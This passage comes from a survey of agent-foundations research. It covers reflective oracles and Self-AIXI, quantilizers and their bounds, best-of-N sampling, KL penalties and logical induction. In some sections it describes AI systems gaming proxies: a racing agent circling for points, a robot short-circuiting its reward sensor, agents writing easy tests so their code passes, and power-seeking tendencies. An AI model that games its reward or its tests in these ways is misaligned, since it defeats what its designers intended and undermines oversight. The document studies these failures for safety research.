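Wyeth and colleagues filled this gap with the class of policies that machines with a reflective oracle can compute. *Q* serves as the self-model. A machine with the oracle can estimate the value of each action, but these estimates can't break an exact tie. The agent therefore uses the oracle to choose, as the agents in the 2015 paper do. A machine with the oracle can run this whole procedure, so Self-AIXI's policy is in the class. The Google team independently showed that reflective oracles solve this problem.

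The proof that Self-AIXI becomes as good as AIXI is still incomplete. Catt and colleagues also assumed, roughly, that the self-model's predicted behaviour doesn't become much worse after actions the agent would not normally take. Wyeth and colleagues call this condition "slightly unnatural" and point out that nobody has shown that it holds for any pair of policy and environment classes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a closely related condition fails for Solomonoff mixtures. The Google team avoided needing the condition by letting its agents plan further ahead as time passes.

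### Agents inside the universe they predict

Self-AIXI keeps its model of itself separate from its model of the world. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues combined the two. Each of their agent's hypotheses is a "universe" that gives a probability to every sequence of actions and observations, and so describes both the agent and its surroundings. The agent updates its beliefs after its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can change its beliefs about other agents.

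Such an agent needs a grain of truth because its predictions are certain to approach the truth only if its prior includes the universe it lives in, which contains the agent itself and perhaps others that use the same kind of predictor. In another 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter studied joint AIXI, an agent that lacks a grain of truth. Joint AIXI uses ordinary Solomonoff induction to predict its actions and observations as one sequence, then plans as well as possible with those predictions. Its own behaviour falls outside its hypotheses, and it never learns to predict certain sequences.

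Reflective oracles repair this in the same way as for AIXI. If the hypotheses are machines with access to the oracle, an agent that predicts with a mixture of them is also such a machine, and the hypotheses include universes containing several such agents. The Google team developed an alternative called the reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers threshold questions about machines, and one has to build a predictor from its answers, as Wyeth and colleagues did with *Q*. With the inductor, programs in the hypothesis class can use the universal predictor itself, and the team proved that a predictor consistent with this arrangement exists. The construction bears on how special reflective oracles are among possible solutions to the grain of truth problem, a question Wyeth and colleagues left open.

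### Cooperation between similar agents

Agents from the 2015 paper defect against each other in the prisoner's dilemma because they follow causal decision theory. The Google team's agents still predict each other, but they follow evidential decision theory, which rates an action by what the agent would expect to happen if it learned that it had taken that action. An agent that believes it faces its own copy therefore treats its decision to cooperate as evidence that the copy will cooperate too. The team chose this rule partly because it gives agents new ways to cooperate. It also fits current AI models, which estimate conditional probabilities and can't easily represent the effect of an intervention.

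A simplicity prior gives agents a reason to expect other agents like themselves. A universe with two copies of one program has a shorter description than a universe with two unrelated programs, because the second copy takes few extra bits to describe. The team proved that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment.

How much similarity the agents must expect depends on the rest of their beliefs. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives an example in which two players with the same prior play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each assigns probability α to the hypothesis that the opponent's move always matches its own, and spreads the rest over strategies that move independently. Let *m* be the probability that an independent opponent keeps defecting forever as long as both players defect.

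In Howard's game, a player who cooperates gains 1 point if the moves match and loses 1 point if the opponent moves independently, so a player cooperates once the matching hypothesis has a probability above one half. If both players start by defecting, each round of mutual defection has probability 1 under the matching hypothesis and usually less under the others. The probability of the matching hypothesis therefore rises towards α/(α + (1 − α)*m*), which is above one half exactly when α is greater than *m*/(1 + *m*).

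If *m* is 0.25, the threshold for α is 0.2. Two players with an α of 0.25 start by defecting, but the probability of matching climbs towards 0.57. When it passes one half, they both switch to cooperation permanently. With an α of 0.1, the probability never gets above 0.31, and they defect forever.

The players in this example are ordinary agents who see themselves as separate from the world. To them, the matching hypothesis means that their own move causes the opponent's. That belief is false, but it still makes them cooperate. Agents that see themselves as part of the world can also cooperate by believing, correctly, that the opponent is a copy of them. The Google team argues that a simplicity prior justifies giving a copy high probability, whereas it would be hard to justify giving high probability to an environment that mimics one's moves.

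The team concluded that mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium for agents that take their similarity into account, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. If such agents share a prior and see all of each other's moves in a repeated game, their play comes close to such an equilibrium, which may not be cooperative. Outside repeated games, the theory rules out very little. For any set of deterministic policies, some beliefs make those policies a subjective equilibrium, because an agent can believe that any change of behaviour would be disastrous and so never test the belief. The argument for cooperation also depends on accepting evidential decision theory, since someone who judges a choice only by what it causes will still recommend defecting against a copy.

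### When every even bit repeats the one before

Kusum applied reflective oracles to a problem about prediction alone. The problem concerns an endless sequence of bits in which every even bit repeats the bit before it. The odd bits follow no rule, and an adversary may even choose them. A good predictor should learn to forecast the even bits with near certainty, whatever the odd bits are. The usual guarantee for Solomonoff induction doesn't establish that it will do so, because the guarantee assumes that some computable process generates the whole sequence.

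Kusum's predictor is *Q*, applied to sequences of bits. Her proof compares *Q* with a hypothesis *ν* made from *Q*'s own forecasts.

1. At odd positions, *ν* gives the same forecast as *Q*. At even positions, it predicts with certainty that the last bit will repeat.
2. A machine with the oracle can compute *Q*'s forecasts and therefore those of *ν*, so *ν* belongs to the class that *Q* dominates. For some number *c*, then, *Q* gives every history at least 2⁻ᶜ times the probability that *ν* gives it.
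3. Divide the probability that *ν* gives to the observed sequence by the probability that *Q* gives to it. The odd positions cancel out. Each even position contributes a factor of 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that *Q* gave to the correct bit.
4. By step 2, the product of all these factors can never exceed 2ᶜ. Since there are infinitely many even positions, *q* must approach 1.

The number *c* is the length in bits of a program for *ν*, plus a constant, and it limits *Q*'s total error in predicting the even bits. If *c* is 20, *Q* can give the correct even bit a probability of 0.5 or less at most 20 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 131 times.

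This argument doesn't work for ordinary Solomonoff induction. No program can list exactly the programs that define a complete probability distribution, so Solomonoff's mixture also includes programs that may stop producing bits. A program can approximate the mixture's probability for a history from below, but a forecast is a ratio of two such probabilities, which programs can generally approximate only in the limit. A hypothesis that copies these forecasts at the odd positions can therefore fall outside the class the mixture dominates. Giving all the programs an ordinary deterministic oracle doesn't help, because the new mixture's forecasts are again too hard for the programs it mixes.

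Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved in 2011 that ordinary Solomonoff induction can miss the pattern. According to Kusum, they used the predictor's own forecasts to choose the odd bits. The resulting sequence always obeys the rule, yet at infinitely many even positions the predictor gives the correct bit a probability below some fixed number less than 1. They also proved that a normalized version, rescaled so that its forecasts add up to 1, learns every computable rule of this deterministic kind. The unavailable comparison therefore can't fully explain the failure, and the probability lost to programs that stop must matter too.

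Kusum's method also works for rules that only limit a probability, for example that each even bit repeats the bit before it with a probability of at least 0.9. The comparison hypothesis then keeps *Q*'s forecast if it is within the permitted range and otherwise moves it to the nearest end. If *c* is again 20, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 693. Vanessa Kosoy had proved a more general convergence result in 2017, but for a forecaster designed for the purpose, while Kusum's result applies to the reflective version of Solomonoff's own predictor. Kusum also used a similar method of betting against *Q*'s forecasts to prove that they are calibrated on every sequence.

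### Links between the papers

Kusum's proofs start from *Q*, whose construction relies on the way a reflective oracle completes the probabilities of machines that never stop. That in turn depends on the 2015 existence proof. Each of these papers needs the one before it, much as Bernoulli needed Huygens. The Google team also built on the 2016 solution, but its work depends less closely on these earlier papers because the team also constructed a substitute for the oracle.

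The gap in Self-AIXI fits Kuhn's description of a puzzle. Catt and colleagues had stated exactly what was missing, and two groups supplied it in the same year, both using reflective oracles. They had to recognize that a single agent predicting itself faces the problem that Leike and colleagues had solved for many agents.

Wyeth, Hutter, Kusum and the Google team are all outside authors under the definition used here, but most of them have close ties to one another or to the earlier work. Leike and Taylor co-wrote the August 2025 paper, Hutter co-wrote both of the 2025 papers that use reflective oracles, and Wyeth mentored Kusum.

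The work would probably not exist without researchers on AIXI. Hutter, who had drawn attention to the grain of truth problem, co-authored both the Self-AIXI paper and the 2011 paper on selected bits. MIRI's researchers supplied the technique, which others later applied mostly to problems from the AIXI community. The Google team had its own problem, how learning agents can deal with other learning agents, but it also chose AIXI as its framework.

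The papers also leave well-defined problems for others to solve. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had asked whether normalized Solomonoff induction learns computable rules that involve chance, such as a rule that each even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it with probability 0.9. Kusum answered the corresponding question for the reflective predictor, but the original question remains open. She also constructed a variant of *Q* whose forecasts can be used to compute every hypothesis in the class. The variant stores the other hypotheses' probabilities in its forecasts for histories made up of some number of 1s followed by a 0, and any sequence begins with at most one such history. Nobody has shown whether every hypothesis can also be computed from the forecasts of *Q* itself.

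## Quantilizers: the bound, its limits and its use in machine learning

FairBot and the agents built with reflective oracles pursue whatever goal their designers give them. Taylor designed quantilizers for cases in which that goal is subtly wrong. Designers usually have to use a proxy, a measurable target that roughly tracks what they want. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, gives the example of a program that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It maximized its score by circling in a small area and repeatedly hitting the same boost, and never completed the race.

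Demski and Garrabrant call the general problem extremal Goodhart, after the economist Charles Goodhart. A proxy can track the real aim well among typical options but be unrelated to it among the options that score highest. Weak optimization may not reveal this, because a weak optimizer never reaches those options.

### The definition and the bound

A quantilizer needs a trusted distribution over actions, called the base distribution, which could weight each action by how likely a person is to take it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and samples from the top fraction *q* of the base distribution.

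Let γ(*a*) be the base probability of action *a*, and *Q*(*a*) the probability that the quantilizer takes it. For actions inside the top fraction *q*, *Q*(*a*) = γ(*a*)/*q*, and for actions below it, *Q*(*a*) = 0. An action on the boundary gets whatever probability remains. Suppose four actions, from worst to best, have base probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. With *q* = 0.25, the quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.1/0.25 = 0.4 and the second best, which is on the boundary, with the remaining probability of 0.6. With *q* = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as *q* approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer over the actions that the base distribution includes.

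Taylor's guarantee concerns harm that the utility function leaves out. Let the hidden cost of action *a* be *c*(*a*), which can be any non-negative number.

1. By definition, *Q*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)/*q* for every action.
2. Multiplying both sides by the cost gives *Q*(*a*)*c*(*a*) ≤ γ(*a*)*c*(*a*)/*q*.
3. Adding up over all actions, the quantilizer's expected cost is at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution.

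The proof doesn't depend on which actions are costly, so the designer doesn't need to identify them. A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of the base distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

Suppose that one action in 10,000 drawn from the base distribution is disastrous. Let the cost be 1 for a disaster and 0 otherwise, so the expected cost is the probability of a disaster. With *q* = 0.01, this probability is at most 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 percent, whereas a maximizer that ranks a disastrous action first always takes it. The probability reaches 1 percent if all the disastrous actions rank in the top 1 percent, because they then make up one hundredth of the actions the quantilizer draws from. If they all rank lower, the quantilizer never takes them.

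Step 2 fails if the utility function also leaves out benefits, since these count as negative losses. Carey extended the bound to cover hidden benefits of at most *b* per action. If the base distribution's average hidden loss, net of hidden benefits, is *k*, the quantilizer's is at most *k*/*q* + (1 − *q*)*b*/*q*. With *k* = 1, *b* = 2 and *q* = 0.1, the limit rises from 10 to 28. The limit is higher because hidden benefits can offset large losses in the base distribution's average, and the quantilizer may select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones.

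### Why no other rule guarantees more

Taylor also proved that a quantilizer is the best choice for someone who knows nothing about the hidden cost except its average under the base distribution. Suppose a designer will accept an expected cost of at most 100 times that average, whatever the cost function turns out to be. The argument, which Carey restates, is as follows.

1. Consider a rule that takes some action more than 100 times as often as the base distribution does. All of the hidden cost could come from that one action, and the rule would then exceed the designer's limit.
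2. An acceptable rule can therefore take each action at most 100 times as often as the base distribution does.
3. To get the highest expected utility within this limit, a rule should take the best action as often as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1. This rule is the 0.01-quantilizer.

A rule that has any chance of taking an action the base distribution never includes risks an unlimited loss. Carey points out that this affects methods that choose a single action by maximizing a weighted sum of reward and similarity to human behaviour. When actions form a continuum, each one has a base probability of zero, so these methods have no guarantee.

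The designer still has to choose *q*. Suppose the utilities of base actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and their average hidden cost is at most 0.005 on the same scale. A quantilizer's average utility is then 1 − *q*/2, and its average hidden cost is at most 0.005/*q*.

| *q* | Average utility | Limit on average hidden cost | Guaranteed net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
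| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0005 |

The best guarantee comes at *q* = 0.1. Lowering *q* to 0.01 gains 0.045 in utility but adds 0.45 to the possible hidden cost, so the guarantee is no better than plain imitation's. Someone who watches only average utility would still see steady improvement all the way down the table. Demski and Garrabrant describe this danger as a knob that seems to improve performance while it raises the risk, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

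### Where the protection runs out

The bound is relative to the base distribution, so a quantilizer's safety depends on that distribution. If one in a hundred actions drawn from it is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer may choose a disastrous action every time. Demski and Garrabrant ask where trusted distributions would come from, and how anyone would estimate their expected error. Human behaviour is the usual suggestion, but an AI system would have to learn a model of it. If people take a disastrous action once in 10,000 choices and the model does so once in 1,000, the worst-case risk at *q* = 0.01 rises from 1 percent to 10 percent.

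Repeated choices weaken the bound much further. If an agent makes five independent choices with *q* = 0.1, each can be 10 times as likely as under the base distribution, so a particular series of five can be 10⁵ (100,000) times as likely.

Suppose a human trader places a large sell order on one day in ten, at random. A single order does no harm, but five in a row crash the market. The trader would crash the market in one five-day week out of 100,000. If the utility function ranks large sell orders highest, a 0.1-quantilizer that imitates the trader places one every day and is certain to crash the market. Checking each order separately would not reveal the problem. The same problem arises if five copies of the quantilizer trade on the same day.

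The agent could instead choose a plan for the whole week, which would bring the factor back down to 10. It would have to sample and compare entire plans, including how to respond to events. If it kept choosing day by day, it could hold the total factor at 10 only by sampling from the top 63 percent each day. Over 100 days, it would have to sample from the top 98 percent each day, which is almost the same as imitating the trader.

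MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games and when the ordinary actions in the base distribution tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

Another worry is that a cautious agent might build an incautious one. The economist Herbert Simon described satisficers, agents that accept the first action above some threshold of utility. Building a maximizer is a very effective way to exceed such a threshold, so a satisficer may well do it. A quantilizer is partly protected, because if people would build a maximizer in one case out of a million, a 0.01-quantilizer does so in at most one out of 10,000.

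Demski and Garrabrant note that a quantilizer has no special reason to keep quantilizing when it improves itself or designs a successor. The bound limits how often it takes unusual steps, but rewriting code is a normal step for a system that imitates software engineers.

### Many steps with costs that add up

The factor of 100,000 arises when the damage depends on a combination of choices. If each order instead had its own hidden cost, and the damage were the sum of those costs, the quantilizer's total over five days would be at most 10 times the trader's.

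Vanessa Kosoy extended this more favourable case in *Quantilal control for finite MDPs*. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model of a series of decisions in which the agent takes an action at each step. The action and the current state determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. Kosoy replaced the unknown cost with an unknown penalty in the reward function. The expected total penalty depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Taylor's argument then applies to these frequencies rather than to the probability of an entire series of actions.

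Kosoy proved that the best policy under this limit never needs to remember how the agent reached its current state. If the agent discounts future rewards at a constant rate, the policy doesn't need to change over time either. A computer can also find the policy in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The first proof covered approximations of any chosen accuracy, and *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) extended it to the exact policy in April 2018.

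This solves the trader's problem only if the designer includes the number of recent sell orders in the state, because otherwise the penalty can't represent the crash. With that number included, "four large orders so far" is its own state, and a fifth order in that state can have its own penalty. Adding more history would cover more kinds of coordinated harm, but the number of states grows quickly.

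### Rewards that may be false

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) applies quantilization to agents whose reward signal is sometimes wrong. In one example, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, which then gives the maximum reward. The five researchers worked at the Australian National University and DeepMind.

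"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" first shows that no agent can cope with arbitrary errors in its reward sensor. For any world with true rewards between 0 and 1, there could be a second world in which every true reward *r* is replaced by 1 − *r* and sensor errors hide the difference. The agent observes the same things in both worlds and so behaves the same way, which means that the better it does in one, the worse it does in the other. A robot, for example, can't tell whether its reward for showering or its reward for baking cakes is false.

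Everitt and colleagues then assumed that at most a small fraction *f* of states have false rewards. They also assumed that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are plentiful (for example, at least half of the states have a reward of one half or more). Even under these assumptions, an agent that maximizes its observed reward can end up with almost no true reward, because the state with the highest observed reward may be one whose reward is false. An agent that uses Bayes' rule to allow for false rewards can do just as badly.

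Their quantilizing agent explores every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there.

1. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states qualify.
2. The chance of picking a state with a false reward is therefore at most *f*/(1 − δ).
3. Any other state the agent picks truly earns at least δ, so its average reward is at least δ(1 − *f*/(1 − δ)).
4. The best threshold is δ = 1 − √*f*, which guarantees an average of (1 − √*f*)².

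If 0.1 percent of states have false rewards, the agent averages at least 0.94 out of 1.

Whether an agent randomizes over actions or over states matters a great deal. Reinforcement learners commonly explore by occasionally taking random actions. Suppose one action leads to an honest state with a reward just under 1, and 99 others lead to the same false state, where the observed reward is exactly 1. A learner that explores with random actions spends nearly all its time in the false state. The quantilizing agent chooses randomly between the two states, so it gets an honest reward half the time.

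Everitt and colleagues also developed a general version for worlds where an agent can't stay in one state. It chooses among policies that collect their rewards from different states. Choosing at random among successful policies wouldn't help, because all of them might be collecting false reward from the same state. Everitt and colleagues describe the general version as impractical because of the data and computing power it needs.

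Their guarantee assumes that false rewards are rare instead of relying on a trusted base distribution. That assumption is reasonable for a faulty sensor in one corner of a house. It is harder to defend for an agent clever enough to tamper with its own sensor, because the agent could then produce false rewards almost anywhere.

### Tests with human demonstrations

Carey, at Oxford University, asked when quantilization beats both imitation and full optimization. If what the proxy leaves out can be arbitrarily bad but only moderately good, quantilization gives the best guarantee. If it can be arbitrarily good but only moderately bad, no strategy guarantees more than the better of imitation and full optimization. If it can be arbitrarily good or arbitrarily bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

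Carey then tested all three approaches on modified versions of standard tasks.

| Task | Proxy reward | True aim | Human episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean at the ankle | Stay up and move forward | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human episodes by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate only the best of them. A separate imitator learned from all the episodes, and a reinforcement learner maximized the proxy directly.

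The reinforcement learners gamed the proxy in every task. In Mountain Car the learner parked on the right-hand hill, in Hopper it leaned forward and fell over, and in Video Pinball it kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better on the true objective in all three tasks.

The quantilizers did less well against plain imitation. In Hopper, the quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 did much better than the imitator, but those with larger *q* were hardly better than the imitator. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitators. Carey writes in the abstract that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks", which is true of the reinforcement learners but not of the imitators.

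The theory also failed to predict where quantilization would work best. The guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, since the missing part of the reward there was a pure penalty, but the results on that task were weak. A lack of data may be one reason. The top 1 percent of episodes is about 38 episodes for Hopper but only 4 for Video Pinball. The proof assumes that the agent samples exactly from the top fraction, and a network can't learn to do that from a handful of examples.

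### A test case for theorems about power-seeking

Quantilizers also appear in research on whether AI systems tend to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) begins with a choice in the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can reach either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. A maximizer goes left in two of them and survives in the other four, because survival leads to more outcomes.

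Their theorem generalizes this count to decision rules that don't maximize anything. Suppose that for each assignment of goals that makes a rule favour outcome *A*, there are *n* ways to rearrange the goals so that it favours *B*, and no two assignments share a rearrangement. Then at least *n* times as many assignments make the rule favour *B* as make it favour *A*. If *B* is a set of outcomes that require staying alive or keeping control of resources, the rule tends to seek power under most goals.

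Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), uses a quantilizer with a uniform base distribution as one of its test cases. In the Pac-Man example, this quantilizer with *q* = 2/3 picks one of its two best outcomes at random. It is certain to survive if death ranks last, and otherwise has an even chance of surviving. No assignment of utilities makes death more likely than survival, so this quantilizer also tends to keep its options open.

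Quantilizers are supposed to be safe because their base distribution makes harmful actions rare, and a uniform base distribution removes that feature. Suppose the base distribution instead gives 98 percent to going left and 1 percent to each fruit. With *q* = 0.5, the quantilizer goes left at least 96 percent of the time, whatever its utilities are. The same calculation applies if the 98 percent outcome is leaving people in charge. A quantilizer avoids seizing power only if its base distribution gives that a low probability.

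These extensions have little in common except that they build on Taylor's paper. Kosoy kept the unknown cost, Everitt and colleagues kept the random choice among good options, Carey kept the theorems, and Turner used only the definition. Carey presents the experiments as going further than Everitt and colleagues, but none of Carey's proofs depends on theirs. Apart from Kosoy's second post, which sharpens a result from the first, the work looks more like several separate uses of one idea than like the line from Galileo to Bernoulli.

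### Best-of-N sampling and divergence penalties

Developers of language models use two methods that closely resemble quantilization. In best-of-*N* sampling, one model writes *N* answers to a question, a second model scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring answer. The base distribution is the first model's normal distribution of answers to that question.

Best-of-N can return an answer only if it is among the *N* that the model samples. If the model gives an answer with probability *p*, the chance that it appears among the *N* samples is at most *Np*. Best-of-N therefore returns any given answer at most *N* times as often as the base model does, and by the same steps as before, its expected hidden cost is at most *N* times the base model's. A quantilizer with *q* = 1/*N* has the same guarantee. In the earlier example, where one action in 10,000 is disastrous, choosing the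 best of 100 also leads to disaster at most 1 percent of the time.

The quantilizer scores slightly higher than best-of-100 for the same guarantee, as Taylor's optimality theorem implies. On average, a 0.01-quantilizer's answer ranks above 99.5 percent of the base model's answers, compared with 99.0 percent for best-of-100. About 37 percent of best-of-100's answers fall outside the top 1 percent. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* recommended best-of-N as a simpler method that is "almost as good", and also suggested picking at random from the best few samples. Picking randomly from the top ten of 1,000 answers keeps the limit at a factor of 100 and gives a result very close to an exact quantilizer.

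The other method is used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model to earn high scores from a reward model. They usually subtract from the score a penalty proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from a reference model. The KL divergence is the average, over the trained model's answers, of log(π(*y*)/γ(*y*)), where π(*y*) and γ(*y*) are the probabilities of answer *y* under the trained model and the reference model. If *r*(*y*) is the score of *y* and β is the strength of the penalty, the optimal policy gives *y* a probability proportional to γ(*y*)*e*^(*r*(*y*)/β).

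This policy also favours high-scoring answers that the reference model might plausibly give, but it offers much weaker protection against rare disasters. A 0.01-quantilizer makes every answer in its top fraction 100 times more likely than under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model is ln 100, or about 4.6. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the reference model's answers is disastrous, and that the reward model mistakenly gives those answers a high score and all others the same low score. A policy with the same divergence can then give disastrous answers about 57 percent of the time, compared with 1 percent for the quantilizer.

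The difference arises because the KL divergence averages the logarithms of the probability ratios. If a rare answer becomes 5,700 times likelier, the logarithm of its ratio is only about 8.7, and common answers that become less likely lower the average. A quantilizer's guarantee depends on its limit on how much likelier any single answer can become.

This limit also holds for best-of-N, but only for a single choice. An agent that picks the best of 10 options at each of five steps can make a particular series of actions up to 100,000 times more likely, as with the quantilizing trader.

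The evidence suggests that these methods originated separately from Taylor's paper, despite the similar mathematics. Carey reported in 2019 that the published algorithms for combining imitation with optimization all used a weighted sum of the two, and that none had been designed to deal with errors in the reward. A KL penalty has the same general form. Carey also found that Nikhil Mishra, Pieter Abbeel and Igor Mordatch had independently rediscovered quantilization in 2017. They used it for planning with a learned model of the world, where a plan may look good only because the model is wrong, but they didn't analyse in much detail why it worked.

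Sampling several answers and keeping the best (best-of-N) is even simpler, and people can adopt it without knowing any theory. Another comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* argued that the important part of Taylor's work was the optimality theorem, not the advice to stay close to a safe policy, which modern training already follows. Best-of-N and KL penalties both work without that theorem.

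### What limited optimization costs

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind considered quantilizers as a safeguard for advanced AI and judged them probably not worth using. They discuss quantilizers among designs that might stop a system from gaming its rewards even when its overseers can't detect the gaming, but object that this kind of caution "uniformly restricts the agent's planning and execution capabilities".

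The bound supports the objection because it limits good actions as well as bad ones. If one base action in a million solves a hard problem, a 0.01-quantilizer finds the solution at most once in 10,000 attempts. To succeed reliably, it would need a *q* of about one in a million, and the bound would then give no protection against disasters that occur once in 10,000 base actions.

Shah and colleagues were more hopeful about limiting how far ahead a system plans. They cite a 2025 experiment by Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues on agents that write both a program and the tests for it. An ordinary agent can learn to write easy tests that its program will pass. Farquhar and colleagues prevented this by having an overseer approve the tests on their merits and never rewarding the tests for their effect on the later program. According to Shah and colleagues, this work was the notable exception among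 the approaches they grouped with quantilization, most of which nobody had tried in frontier AI systems. Their verdict on quantilizers is therefore a prediction.

The best reply is that performance should be judged on the real task. In Carey's experiments, the unrestricted learners earned high proxy reward but did worse than the quantilizers at the real task. Restricting optimization reduces performance only where the proxy can be trusted, and a designer who could be sure of that wouldn't need a quantilizer. By Taylor's theorem, no other rule can guarantee more to someone who knows only the base distribution's average hidden cost. Safeguards that sacrifice less performance have to rely on further knowledge, such as the judgment of Farquhar's overseer about which tests are useful.

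MIRI also mentions a variant that limits a system's impact only within a specified domain and allows a large impact elsewhere. The designer would again need extra information, in this case which domain is dangerous.

Building a quantilizer for a realistic task is also hard. LessWrong's reference page *Quantilization* describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design. In an online discussion hosted by Forethought, a proponent of risk-averse AI liked the idea but said that how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. Sampling many answers from an existing language model avoids part of this difficulty, since the model serves as the base distribution, but its developers would still have to show that the model is safe enough to trust.

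Whether the trade is worthwhile depends mostly on how common good actions are compared with disastrous ones. If one base action in 100 solves the task and one in 10,000 is disastrous, a 0.01-quantilizer can succeed about 99 percent of the time with a 1 percent risk of disaster. If solutions are as rare as disasters and the utility function doesn't distinguish between them, no value of *q* makes success more likely than disaster.

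## What was built on logical induction after 2016

A logical inductor assigns probabilities to logical sentences by running an imaginary market. A share in a sentence is meant to be worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.70 amounts to a probability of 0.7. The traders are efficient programs, meaning that they run in polynomial time, and each decides every day what to buy and sell. The inductor revises its prices as new proofs arrive, so that no such trader can make unlimited profits at limited risk. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues explain in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) that a trader could exploit the market if its prices repeatedly failed to reflect a pattern that some fast program can detect.

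*Logical Induction* (2016) describes inductors as "not intended for practical use" and compares them with Solomonoff's uncomputable method of prediction, not with efficient algorithms. Researchers who built on the result mostly reused its argument about traders. They set up a market that no trader can beat, then proved that its prices have some good property by describing a trader who would get rich if the prices lacked it.

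### Forecasts from partial knowledge

Kosoy (2017), in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, applied the argument to sequences of observations. Kosoy was a MIRI research associate and so counts as an insider. A Bayesian forecaster is sure to succeed only if one of its hypotheses describes the whole environment, so the environment has to be simpler than the forecaster. Kosoy wanted forecasts to capture simple features of an environment that is otherwise too complex to predict.

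An incomplete model describes such a feature. Formally, it is the set of every probability distribution over sequences that has the feature. The set is convex, meaning that any mixture of two members is also a member. In one incomplete model, every second bit repeats the bit before it, the pattern that Kusum later studied. In another, each observation is 0, 1 or 2, and each of these always has a probability of at least 0.1. This second model fits any process seen through a sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30 percent of the time.

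Kosoy proved that for any countable list of incomplete models, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every model on the list that the environment satisfies. This holds even if an adversary chooses everything the models leave open and can do so in response to the forecasts.

1. The forecaster announces a probability distribution over the whole future, and gamblers bet against it at the odds this distribution implies.
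2. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that some forecast leaves all the gamblers together without a net profit, whatever happens next.
3. It follows that no single gambler with a limited budget can make an unlimited profit.
4. If a forecast lies outside an incomplete model, some bet has a positive expected profit under every distribution in the model. Kosoy gives each model gamblers who make such bets.
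5. If the environment satisfied the model and the forecasts stayed clearly outside it, one of these gamblers would make an unlimited profit. Step 3 rules this out, so the forecasts must approach the model.

In the sensor example, the forecaster might give the observation 2 a probability of only 0.04. A gambler could then pay 0.04 for a bet that returns 1 if the next observation is 2. The true probability is at least 0.1, so the gambler would gain at least 0.06 per bet on average. If the forecaster kept offering this price, the gambler's total gains would grow without limit.

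The forecaster can also predict observations beyond the next one. In the example with repeating bits, it becomes nearly certain that the pair of bits any fixed number of steps ahead will match.

Kosoy describes the method as a generalization of logical induction. It replaces sentences with observations, which can be random, unlike the fixed theorems that a logical inductor learns from. Kosoy sets aside the question of how to compute the forecasts. A fixed-point theorem alone doesn't provide a program for calculating them, although a program can calculate a logical inductor's prices. Kosoy acknowledges that an earlier method called defensive forecasting used similar ideas to predict one bit at a time, so the market argument was not entirely new in 2016.

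Kusum used reflective oracles instead of a market, and adds the example of a program that learns to label inputs correctly when an adversary chooses them. The program needs a rule for the labels but no theory of where the inputs come from.

### Why an inductor's estimates are not enough to choose an action

An agent could try to make decisions by using a logical inductor to estimate the reward from each action, then taking the action with the highest estimate. According to Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, this fails because it is difficult to say what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, a problem Garrabrant pointed out in 2017.

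Suppose an agent can take either $5 or $10. Early on, a wealthy trader bets that if the agent takes the $10, it will get nothing. The bet pushes the estimated value of taking the $10 close to zero, so the agent takes the $5. The trader loses nothing, because the bet was conditional on the agent taking the $10. The same thing can happen every day. No other trader can profit by correcting the estimate, because bets about an action the agent never takes don't pay out. The agent never discovers that the $10 was the better choice. Whether it gets stuck depends on which traders have the most influence at the start. The algorithm that sets the prices works through a list of all efficient traders, adding one each day and giving more weight to those near the top, and the order of the list is arbitrary.

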